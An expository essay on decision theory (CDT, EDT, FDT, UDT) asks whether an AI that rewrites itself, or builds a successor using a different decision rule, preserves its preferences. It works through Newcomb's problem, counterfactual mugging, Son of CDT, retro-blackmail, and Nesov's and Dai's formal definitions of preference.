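# Passing an AI's preferences to a successor with a different decision theory

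## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Philosophers have proposed several rules, which in some cases give opposite advice. People cannot easily change the rule they choose by, but an AI system that could edit its own code or write a program to replace itself might. It would then matter whether its preferences, meaning what it is trying to bring about, stay the same after the change.

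Suppose an AI has a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. It also has a prior P, the probabilities it assigned to possible worlds before it observed anything, and a decision theory D, the rule that turns its beliefs and utility function into a choice. If the AI concludes that D is defective and writes a successor that uses a different theory, D′, what must the successor contain to have the same preferences as the original?

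The obvious way for an agent to pass on its preferences is to give its successor a copy of its utility function, U. Whether that is enough depends on how fully U specifies what the agent wants, and how much also depends on the decision theory that acts on U.

### Expected utility, and four ways to work it out

The main theories all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the utility of each by its probability if the agent does the act, and adds up the results. Then it picks the act with the highest total:

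EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

Here a is the act and o ranges over the outcomes. An even chance of 10 or 0 scores 5, so it ranks above a guaranteed 4.

The theories differ in how they interpret the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, follow the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable. If Joyce is right, replacing D with D′ looks harmless, because U stays the same and only the probabilities that multiply it change.

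Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two standard rules. Let s be some fact that the agent can neither see nor causally affect, such as the contents of a sealed box, and suppose that s and the act together settle the outcome. The formulas that Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set side by side then reduce to these:

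CDT: choose the a with the highest Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

EDT: choose the a with the highest Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

EDT and CDT differ only in which probability of the hidden fact s they use. An EDT agent uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that the agent does a, because it treats its own act as evidence about s. A CDT agent uses P(s), because its act cannot influence s.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. It starts from the thought that a decision procedure is a mathematical function, and that other things in the world may run the same function or contain a model of it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, so anyone who imagines one of them giving a different answer had better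 imagine the other doing so too. Write F for the agent's own decision function and x for what it has observed:

FDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

E stands for expected value. The "do" means setting the function's output to a and recomputing everything that depends on that output, including copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it. The agent therefore needs a map of what depends on F. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to draw such a map in general, so FDT is less fully specified than CDT.

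Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai's algorithm picks the best output for whatever input it receives, without first discarding the possible worlds that the input rules out. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, restate the idea as a choice among policies, where a policy assigns an act to every possible observation:

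UDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ P(o if π) · U(o), where P is the prior, then do what π prescribes for x

As in FDT, the "if" here means that copies and predictions of the agent vary along with the policy. The two theories are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies. The theories agree on the two problems below.

### Newcomb's problem

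The philosopher Robert Nozick published this problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B or take both. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if it predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise. Dollars stand for utility.

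An EDT agent reasons that taking B alone would be strong evidence of a full box:

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box, and usually leaves rich.

A CDT agent assigns some probability p to B being full and keeps p the same whichever choice it considers, because its choice can't affect whether the predictor filled the box. Taking B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The second is $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument too, so the CDT agent usually finds B empty.

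An FDT agent calculates the same two totals as the EDT agent, $990,000 and $11,000, but reasons differently. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so when the agent supposes that the function outputs "one box", it supposes that the model did too. A UDT agent also takes one box. It learns nothing beforehand that its policy could depend on, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

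EDT and FDT recommend different actions when the correlation between an action and an outcome doesn't depend on a model of the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of infection, so an EDT agent doesn't stroke the kitten, while a CDT agent does. An FDT agent would stroke it too, by the argument Yudkowsky and Soares give for a parallel case, because the parasite doesn't predict anyone's decisions.

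Which of these agents is right is still disputed. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Two-boxers know that one-boxers end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends two-boxing even in a variant where both boxes are transparent. It argues that the agent is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both, and that the wealth of those who decline the extra money is a reward for irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, not to how it reasons, and that any agent is free to be predictably a one-boxer. An AI that moves from CDT to FDT is therefore taking a side in an unresolved dispute rather than correcting a known error.

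### Counterfactual mugging

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other three theories. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents a problem that divides the four differently. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads, and must then decide whether to pay. (Nesov's figures were $100 and $10,000, with heads and tails swapped.)

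A CDT agent refuses to pay because it knows the coin came up heads, so paying would only make it $10 poorer. An EDT agent also refuses because, given heads, learning that it had paid would only mean learning that it had lost $10.

A UDT agent pays because it chooses the policy that looked best from the prior, when heads and tails each had a probability of one half. Paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0. An FDT agent pays for much the same reason. When it sees heads, it learns that it is setting its decision function's output for the input "heads". It still includes tails in the calculation, and on tails Omega's payment depends on that same output.

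Omega's predictions need not be perfect. Dai finds that the agent should pay if doing so raises the chance of a favourable prediction by enough. With the sums used here, that means ten percentage points.

Nesov presents the case as a real puzzle. Anyone who had known of the deal in advance would gladly have committed to paying, but the agent in this story had no chance to learn of it beforehand. If it pays, it gives up real money for the sake of a branch that it knows did not happen.

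The mugging also complicates the obvious answer to the opening question. Suppose that after seeing heads, the AI writes a UDT successor to deal with Omega, whose predictions cover whatever the AI writes. The AI copies U exactly. If it also passes on its current beliefs, in which heads is certain, the successor's best policy is to refuse to pay, but if it passes on its original prior, the successor pays. The two versions act differently despite having the same utility function and decision theory. For an agent that updates on evidence, the prior often matters less as observations accumulate. A UDT agent always uses its original prior, so somebody has to decide which probabilities go into it.

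### Rewriting oneself and building another agent

So far "successor" has covered both the program an AI becomes by editing its own code and a separate program it builds to take over. Editing and building are the same choice, because in both cases the agent acts now, a certain program runs later, and the agent scores its action by the outcomes that follow. The formula for expected utility has no term that marks one of the later programs as "me".

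*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. For such an agent, its future self is another part of the environment, and Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. They add that the first agent decides everything about the successor, but the successor may be far more capable, so a mistake in the handover can be hard to undo.

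Self-rewriting is still an ordinary kind of act, despite two complications. The old program may keep running alongside the new one, which changes the outcomes to be scored. And a utility function that refers to "me" needs a rule for whether the successor counts.

Choosing a decision theory therefore becomes an ordinary decision, a point Soares and Fallenstein credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The AI has to judge D′ using D, the rule it already has. A CDT agent will judge the new program by what writing it would cause, while an EDT agent will judge it by how good or bad the news of having written it would be.

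### Three tests of a faithful successor

Call any difference between what the predecessor preferred and what the successor pursues a distortion. There is more than one way to check for it:

1. The utility test: the successor holds the same utility function.
2. The choice test: the successor makes the same choices as the predecessor would in the same states of knowledge.
3. The endorsement test: the predecessor, judging by its own standards, has no wish to change the successor.

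A successor can pass some of these and fail others, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose that on Monday a CDT agent can rewrite itself. On Tuesday the predictor examines whatever program is then on the machine, and fills box B or leaves it empty. On Wednesday that program chooses which boxes to take.

The simplest successor is an exact copy of the agent. It has the same U and makes the same choices, so it passes the utility test and the choice test, but it fails the endorsement test. On Monday the prediction has not yet been made, and the program that the agent leaves on the machine will cause it. By its own causal reckoning, the agent values a program that will take both boxes, as the copy will, at $11,000 and a program that will take only B at $990,000. It would therefore pay almost $979,000 to leave the second program instead of the copy.

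If the predecessor writes an FDT successor with the same U, that successor passes the utility test and, on this problem, the endorsement test. It fails the choice test because on Wednesday it leaves behind $1,000 that the predecessor would have taken.

A successor can also fail only the utility test. Suppose the predecessor runs FDT and writes a CDT successor, but adds a bonus to the utility function worth $2,000 for leaving box A where it is. The successor now takes one box, as its predecessor would have done, and the predecessor would not object to the result. Watching the successor's choice in this problem would not reveal the changed utility function. But if box A held $1,500 and there were no predictor, the successor would leave the money and its predecessor would have taken it.

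The result of the endorsement test also depends on when the rewriting happens. If it happens on Tuesday night instead of Monday, after the predictor has finished, the CDT agent regards the contents of box B as settled. An FDT successor would then only cost the agent $1,000, so it doesn't want one, even though neither the successor nor the utility function has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because under CDT an agent should abandon CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way. The resulting hybrid is known in the field as Son of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

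Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar case, in which a CDT agent's preferences stay fixed but the act it judges best depends on when it is asked. They conclude more generally that what an agent is aiming at depends on both its preferences and its method for working out what would happen under each act, and they call this combination an "optimization target". This is compatible with Joyce's claim that the theories share one account of value, but it makes that claim less reassuring. On their account, a designer who has given a system the right preferences must still give it the right way of evaluating its options.

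## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

A CDT agent that foresees Newcomb's problem will try to stop itself from taking both boxes. The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes an agent that pays $100, before the predictor arrives, for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. An AI that can rewrite its own code can bind its later self more cheaply, and the binding lasts because the rewritten program will have no reason to undo the change.

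### Deriving Son of CDT

Call the moment of the rewrite t0. The agent ranks the programs it could install as it ranks any other acts, by what installing them would cause. Write q for a program, and s for everything that installing it cannot affect:

Choose the q with the highest Σ P₀(s) · U(s, q)

P₀ stands for the agent's probabilities at t0, after everything it has observed so far. The rest follows in three steps.

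1. If a predictor will scan the machine after t0, the program that the agent installs will cause the prediction. The agent therefore wants a program that takes one box, as it did on Monday in the earlier example.
2. If the predictor scanned the machine before t0, the contents of box B are part of s and no rewrite can change them. The agent therefore wants a program that takes both boxes, as it did on Tuesday night.
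3. A program can behave differently in the two cases. The agent therefore writes one that takes a single box against predictors who scanned after t0 and both boxes against predictors who scanned earlier.

In Arbital's general statement of the result, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. Its successor, Son of CDT, follows logical decision theory (a family that includes FDT and UDT) for correlations that form after 7am, and CDT for correlations that formed before. The agent doesn't need to list the problems its successor will face. Suppose someone copies the agent and makes the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Son of CDT cooperates with a copy made after 7am but defects against one made at 6am, even though that copy also rewrote itself at 7am and now runs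 an identical program.

The early predictor, scanning at 6am, can foresee the rewrite and work out which program will be choosing at 9am, so it is no worse informed than the late one. The CDT agent accepts this, but denies that anything it does at 7am can affect what the predictor concluded at 6am.

Nobody has written out Son of CDT in full, and Arbital presents the 7am rule as what its supporters generally think the algorithm would be. The derivation also assumes fair problems, in which an agent's reward depends on how it behaves. A CDT agent that expected large prizes for choosing in alphabetical order would write a successor that did so.

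### What the cut-off costs

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem twice, once with a predictor who scanned the agent before t0 and once with one who scanned it after t0. Both predictors are always right.

| Agent | Early scan | Late scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Son of CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT from the start | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

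Rewriting itself gains the CDT agent $999,000, but it still ends up $999,000 behind the agent that ran FDT all along. It doesn't consider this a mistake, because at t0 it can work out that the early predictor has almost certainly left box B empty, and it concludes that the $1,000 in box A is all it can get from those boxes.

The CDT agent ends up poorer only because it is free to write in the exception for early predictors. Suppose it could choose only between an exact copy of itself and a plain FDT successor, and could not add the exception. It would calculate that FDT gains $999,000 on the late problem and loses $1,000 on the early one, so it would install FDT. The early predictor would have foreseen that and filled the box, so the agent would collect the full $2,000,000.

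A defender of CDT can answer that the FDT agent had better options. Arbital quotes a passage in which Joyce imagines a two-boxer who admits wishing she were the one-boxing type. Joyce says the two-boxer is wishing for the one-boxer's options, not endorsing the one-boxer's choice. An AI that can rewrite itself can act on that wish for every future prediction, but not for predictions already made.

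### Causes, not dates

Yudkowsky considered an AI that boots up as a CDT agent on July 11, 2018. He concluded that it would rewrite itself to abandon classical CDT for any Newcomb-like problem that arises from causal interaction with it after that date, and to keep using CDT for everything else.

The date is only a rough guide, because the CDT agent cares whether its rewrite causes the prediction. Suppose a predictor copies the AI's code on July 10 and runs the copy in August to decide how to fill the boxes. August comes after the rewrite, but the prediction depends only on the old code, so Son of CDT takes both boxes. If the predictor instead watches the new program run in August and reaches the same conclusion, Son of CDT takes one box. Son of CDT also ignores its correlation with agents so far away that no signal from the rewrite can reach them. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the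 successor acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. This puts it between CDT and UDT.

Son of CDT keeps the same cut-off date when it writes its own successors. Suppose that in 2020 it considers moving the date forward from 2018. The new program would take both boxes against anyone who had scanned the machine in 2019. Son of CDT would expect to lose $999,000 each time, because it counts its influence on those predictors. If it moved the date back to 2016, it would expect to lose $1,000 whenever it met a predictor who had scanned it in 2017. Arbital notes that every later agent in the line inherits the same cut-off.

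### Retro-blackmail

So far the agent has lost a prize because of the cut-off. Soares and Fallenstein describe how someone could also use it to take money from the agent.

Suppose an AI has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher has a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, it can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent is a good target because, once the virus is out, it will pay $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. If it can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code, it will make itself into an agent that refuses to pay, and the researcher won't release the virus.

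In the "retro" version, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to work out how the AI will rewrite itself, if at all. If the AI were going to write a program that refuses, the researcher would foresee this and hold the virus back.

The CDT agent doesn't install the refusal, because doing so cannot affect what the researcher concludes from the original code. If the researcher has concluded that the AI will refuse, there will be no virus and the rewrite makes no difference. If the researcher has concluded that the AI will pay, the virus is coming, and a program that refuses will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. By this reasoning, installing the refusal can cost $50 million and can never gain anything. The researcher foresees the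 agent's decision, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the refusal.

Rewriting itself sooner would not help the agent, because its original code exists from its first moment and no later rewrite can causally affect what people infer from that code. Having CDT choose whole policies instead of single acts is not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein find that this variant refuses the ordinary blackmail but still pays in the retro case.

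An agent that ran FDT from the start would refuse, so the researcher would have no reason to release the virus. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in a similar blackmail case, an FDT agent would not want to switch to CDT even after receiving the demand. They describe FDT as stable in fair problems "so far as we know", based on experience rather than proof.

### What an EDT agent would build

An EDT agent at t0 would judge each program by how good the news would be that it had written that program. Writing a program that takes one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B, even if the predictor scanned the machine last week. The EDT agent's successor would therefore take one box against both early and late predictors and collect $2,000,000.

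Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different weakness, which depends on what the agent has already learned. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an EDT agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who always predicts correctly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all of this. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because refusing would be evidence of a scandal.

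Before any message arrives, the agent can see that paying is a bad policy. It expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million if it is going to pay, but only $0.6 million if it is going to refuse. So an EDT agent will write a program that refuses, but only if it rewrites itself before reading the message.

### Has the successor lost anything?

Son of CDT passes the utility test because it holds an exact copy of U, and it passes the endorsement test because the agent that wrote it would not change anything in it. Those two tests may be sufficient, in which case the preferences have survived and only the policy looks odd.

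*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, contains an argument that supports this view. In a problem of Ahmed's, box A is empty and box B holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only B. After choosing its boxes, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The agent trusts the predictor, so it knows that it will bet on "right" and can reasonably take only B, expecting $125 in total. Yet taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would have paid $50 more, whatever the predictor had foreseen.

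According to the commentary, CDT makes no mistake here. The agent doesn't control its later bet while it is choosing boxes, and it can no longer change its choice of boxes when it bets, so the better combination was never available. On this view, an agent should treat its later acts as it would treat someone else's.

An AI that can rewrite itself does control, at t0, what the later program will do, so the argument defends Son of CDT better than it defends plain CDT. At t0 the agent did the best it could with what it controlled, which did not include predictions others had already made. Anyone who trusts a CDT agent's decisions in general has the same reason to trust its choice of successor, and any general objection to those decisions already applied before the rewrite.

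Nesov, who posed the counterfactual mugging, argued in 2016 that the successor's values are themselves wrong. An agent that expects to make observations can change itself beforehand so that it will still care about the possibilities those observations rule out. In Nesov's view, a CDT agent does this when it writes a successor that takes one box. But the successor's values still ignore every counterfactual outside the future of the rewrite. Nesov concludes that the real difficulty is stating the values properly, so that they stay fixed while the procedures that act on them vary.

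The mugging shows what the successor ignores. Suppose Omega tosses two coins and offers the usual deal on each, in which the AI is asked to pay $10 on heads and can gain $100 on tails. Omega bases its predictions on the program it finds on the machine after t0. The AI learns before t0 that the first coin landed heads, and after t0 that the second did too.

Son of CDT pays on the second coin. At t0 tails still had a probability of one half, so a program that pays was worth the same $45 as before. It refuses to pay on the first coin because P₀ gives tails a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$10. In general, it pays if P₀ gives tails a probability above 1/11. A UDT agent that kept its original prior would pay on both coins.

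In this example, Son of CDT behaves exactly like a UDT agent with P₀ as its prior, so it gives no weight to any world it had already ruled out at t0. This limitation is separate from the one in retro-blackmail, where the agent hasn't ruled out the better outcome but believes its choice has no bearing on whether that outcome occurs.

U scores the outcomes of the two coins in the same way, which suggests that the values are intact and only the probabilities have changed. But behaviour alone can't confirm this, because an agent that gives the tails world no probability acts the same as one that gives it some probability and doesn't care what happens there.

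Whether this is a distortion also depends on which predecessor we compare the successor with. The agent at t0 had already stopped counting the world in which the first coin landed tails, and Son of CDT preserves that agent's preferences. A day earlier, before seeing the first coin, the same agent would have wanted a successor that pays on both. This difference in preferences arose when the agent updated on what it saw, and the rewrite makes it permanent. As Yudkowsky puts it, one temporal self wins out over all the others. Someone who thinks agents should drop the possibilities they have ruled out will see nothing wrong with that.

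### Two replies on behalf of CDT

One reply is that the difference between Son of CDT and FDT soon fades, because more of the predictors that Son of CDT meets will have studied the new program rather than the old one. If it plays Newcomb's problem a hundred times and only one of the predictors scanned it before t0, it earns $99,001,000 where FDT would earn $100,000,000, and an observer might find the two hard to tell apart. But some early correlations never disappear. A thief can keep a copy of the original code for years, and the rewrite can never affect some distant agents. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such cases are.

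The other reply is that a CDT agent might not have the blind spot. The derivation assumed that the agent at t0 knows it is the real one. But an accurate predictor may work by simulating the agent, and the choice would look the same to a good simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines what CDT recommends to an agent that thinks it might be such a simulation.

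In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even though the agent counts only causal effects. This calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money.

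The same reasoning can remove the cut-off at t0. Suppose the early predictor made its forecast by running the original code, including the rewrite. An agent at t0 can't be sure that it isn't inside that run, so writing a program that takes one box may cause the early predictor to fill the box. The reasoning also changes retro-blackmail for an agent that would otherwise expect to pay. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the researcher's simulation. Writing a program that refuses saves the real agent $100 million if the writer is the simulation and costs $50 million if the writer is real, so refusing is better by $25 million on average.

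Predictors are often imperfect, and then it is open to dispute how likely the agent should think it is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is 75% accurate because it tosses a coin, simulating the agent on tails and filling the box at random on heads. The agent's probability of being the simulation is one quarter if it divides belief evenly between heads and tails, or one third if it counts the expected number of copies of itself in each situation. CDT recommends taking one box either way, with an expected advantage of about $249,000 at one quarter and $333,000 at one third.

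To get a general result, Cooper and colleagues use a mathematical function to describe how predictors, twins and other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. They show that if this function is smooth (differentiable), the agent can assign probabilities to being each of these parts so that CDT allows the policy that was best in advance, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy sees no act that would do better. An agent with these beliefs could settle on the best policy without rewriting itself.

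Causal decision theory (CDT) can allow the best policy without guaranteeing that an agent will choose it. In one example, a prisoner has a twin who imitates her imperfectly. The best policy she could choose in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and CDT allows it. But CDT also allows her to defect with certainty, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy.

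The smoothness condition also matters. Dependence can jump, for instance if a predictor fills the box only when the chance of one-boxing passes some threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, CDT rules out the best policy under every reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent is. By reasonable they mean that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

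"Best in advance" also has an evidential meaning in these theorems, since it refers to how well an agent can expect to do given that it has a certain policy. Under CDT, which policy is best in advance depends on when the policies are evaluated. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. If the agent is sure that it is not a simulation, then at any time after its birth, CDT recommends committing to taking both boxes. In retro-blackmail, an AI's original code plays the same role as the genes.

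It is also unclear which predictors the simulation argument covers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that only a predictor who simulates a person's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate, and that CDT then recommends one box, because the person can't tell whether they are the simulation. But EDT and CDT can disagree about much less accurate predictors, since with the usual prizes EDT favours one box once accuracy passes 50.05%. Neal describes realistic predictors who exceed that threshold by using statistical patterns in people's choices, and holds that the rational choice against them is to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even without a simulation, if the prediction is sure to match what the agent does. By Neal's reasoning, a CDT agent whose early predictor had only compared it with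 similar programs would still write a successor that takes both boxes against that predictor.

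## Whether values can be stated apart from the method of choosing

Nesov wanted an agent's values to stay fixed while the procedures that act on them vary. This requires a way to state the values without mentioning a procedure. In 2010 he offered two definitions of preference. An AI that moves from CDT to FDT can keep its preferences under one definition but not under the other, whatever it copies across.

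### Preference as agreement about what to do

In a March 2010 online discussion about building an AI that shares human goals, Nesov proposed that two agents have the same preference if they agree on what to do and what to think in every epistemic state. He used "epistemic state" to mean everything an agent is as a mind, including what it knows.

Another participant objected that an agent in exactly the same state as a person would just be a copy of that person, so all agents would agree trivially. Nesov answered that the agents compare advice and don't swap places. A human and an AI that wants only paperclips can both consider the AI in some particular state, and they will disagree about what it should do there. Write R(J, s) for what agent J, on reflection, would recommend in state s:

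J and K share a preference if R(J, s) = R(K, s) for every s

This resembles the choice test from the start of the report, but it compares considered judgements instead of behaviour. A less skilled successor could share its predecessor's preference and still act worse.

Nesov defined preference this way because the definition makes no reference to the outside world. Designers who write a goal in terms of atoms or people have to worry that their physics is wrong, or that the AI will describe the world using different concepts. If the AI would give the same advice as its designers in every state, they have passed on their preference without translating it.

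When the predictor has filled the boxes and the agent is about to choose, a CDT agent recommends taking both boxes and an FDT agent with the same utility function recommends taking one. They disagree in at least one state, so by this definition they have different preferences, even if they also share a prior. Whenever two decision theories recommend different acts in some state, a successor that follows the new theory there fails the definition. It can pass only by giving the old theory's answer in every state, in which case changing the theory has no effect on what the agent would recommend.

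If a faithful successor is one whose recommendations match the original AI's in every state, then copying the utility function is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A successor with an exact copy can still recommend different actions because it uses a different decision theory, and altering its utility function might remove those differences.

If "on reflection" allows an agent to revise its decision theory, a CDT agent and an FDT agent might eventually agree about how many boxes to take, which would mean they had shared a preference all along. But Nesov acknowledged that this kind of reflection is not available. Philosophers have been reflecting on Newcomb's problem since 1969 without agreeing, so nobody can use idealised reflection to check a successor today.

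Finding out what an agent prefers is also difficult. Dai asked Nesov how the definition would separate true preferences from the effects of limited computing power or faulty hardware. Nesov answered the hardware part, saying that human preference is largely about consequences in the world, which includes an AI's hardware, so an AI with that preference would take care to keep its hardware working. In reply to another participant, he added that many different programs can produce the same behaviour. He strongly suspected that behaviour alone is not enough to define an agent's preference, and that one may have to look at how the agent computes its choices. So even if preference is defined only in terms of what to do, the method of choosing may be part of the evidence for what an agent prefers.

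Researchers who train AI systems need a definition of preference based on what they can observe. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), which describes a way of training agents to be neutral about when they get shut down, uses a behavioural definition on which an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. Under this definition, whether preferences survive a change of decision theory depends on what X and Y are. CDT and FDT agents with the same utility function both choose $10 over $5 when no predictor is involved. They choose differently between one box and two in Newcomb's problem, so they can share preferences between outcomes while differing in their preferences between acts.

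Wolfgang Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference* describes a similar ambiguity within a single agent. Decision theorists usually hold that a rational agent prefers X to Y if and only if X has the higher expected utility, but expected utility can be causal or evidential. In Newcomb's problem, the same person evidentially prefers taking one box and causally prefers taking both. Schwarz considers both notions useful and sees no need to choose between them. An AI passing on its preferences between acts would have to choose, since its successor cannot follow both rankings. It could avoid the conflict by passing on only the utilities of the outcomes, from which both rankings are calculated.

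### Preference as a definition of utility

Later in 2010, Nesov proposed a definition that starts from utility instead of advice. It belongs to an approach he called ambient control. *Ambient decision theory*, a short entry on LessWrong, describes the approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic, a standard formal language for proofs, in place of the "mathematical intuition module" in Dai's version. The agent reasons from a set of axioms to which Nesov adds two definitions:

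- A is the action the agent actually takes. Whatever defines A is the agent.
- U is the utility that actually results. Whatever defines U is the preference.

Until now U has been a function that scores every possible outcome. Here it is a single number, the utility of what really happens. The agent doesn't know this number, or its own action, when it starts to deliberate. It looks for proofs of statements of the form

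[A = X implies U = Y]

where X is an act it can perform and Y is a number. Nesov calls these statements moral arguments. When its time runs out, the agent performs the X that goes with the highest Y it has found.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact copy of the agent and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The preference could then be this definition:

U = 1,000,000 if the copy takes one box, plus 1,000 if the program on the machine takes both

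Either term is zero if its condition fails. The definition doesn't mention A, so the agent has to work out the connection:

1. By definition, A is the output of the agent's own program.
2. The agent proves that the copy and the program on the machine always give the same output as its own program. Both outputs therefore equal A.
3. If A is "one box", then U = 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000.
4. If A is "both boxes", then U = 0 + 1,000 = 1,000.
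5. The agent takes one box.

The definitions of A and U do not refer to each other, so an engineer could replace the program without changing the definition of U. The agent used both definitions to derive how utility depends on action, pairing one box with $1,000,000 and both boxes with $1,000. Nesov considers finding this dependence most of the work of making a decision, and thinks a decision problem should not specify it in advance. He calls this function from acts to utilities the "utility function", so in his vocabulary an agent's utility function depends on its program but its preference does not.

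Suppose the predictor has copied only the part of the program that chooses boxes, and does not foresee that the AI will replace that part with a successor on Tuesday night. The definition of U stays the same. The successor can prove that the program on the machine is its own, but it can't prove that its output matches the copy's, because the copy runs the old code. The successor works through that code and finds that the copy takes one box. Its moral arguments now give $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, so it takes both.

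The preference has survived under Nesov's second definition. The successor acts differently because its choice no longer determines the copy's choice, and the old program would have made the same calculation about any agent that differed from the copy. If the predecessor had passed on its finished table of acts and utilities instead of the definition of U, the successor would have believed that taking both boxes was worth $1,000, and would have taken only one. Nesov points out that the original definition of utility becomes redundant once an agent has proved its moral arguments. This holds for the agent that proved them, but a successor with a different program still needs the original definition.

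A CDT successor could hold the same definition. It would take both boxes even if it could prove that the copy's output equalled its own. So an FDT agent and a CDT agent can share a preference in this sense while disagreeing about Newcomb's problem. Under the earlier definition, they could not share a preference if they disagreed about it.

The successor still needs more than the definition of U to act on it. A CDT agent needs to know which parts of the world its act causes, an EDT agent needs the probability of each outcome given each act, and an FDT agent needs to know what depends on its decision function. A logical definition of U need not contain any of this. An AI that changed its decision theory might therefore have to supply new information about the world before its successor could pursue the same preference.

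Nesov's proof method also depends on how much the agent can prove about itself. In logic, a false statement implies anything. If the agent could prove in advance that it would take both boxes, it could also prove that taking one box implied a utility of ten billion. It would then take one box because of that bogus argument, contradicting its own proof. Nesov avoids this by having the agent act before it can prove what it will do, for instance by limiting the number of proof steps. A successor with a higher limit might prove what it will do and act on a bogus argument, even if the definition of U hasn't changed.

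### Ranking whole histories

In his 2009 post introducing UDT, Dai had suggested a form for preferences that mentions neither the agent's act nor a way of choosing it. List all possible computer programs, P1, P2 and so on, and treat each as a possible world. Running a program produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in that world. Write E1 for the history of P1, E2 for the history of P2, and so on. A preference is then an ordering on the lists

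⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩

In the counterfactual mugging, only two histories matter, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. An agent that pays on heads loses $10 in the heads history and gains $100 in the tails history, while an agent that refuses gets $0 in both. An agent that weights the two histories equally ranks the outcomes of paying higher.

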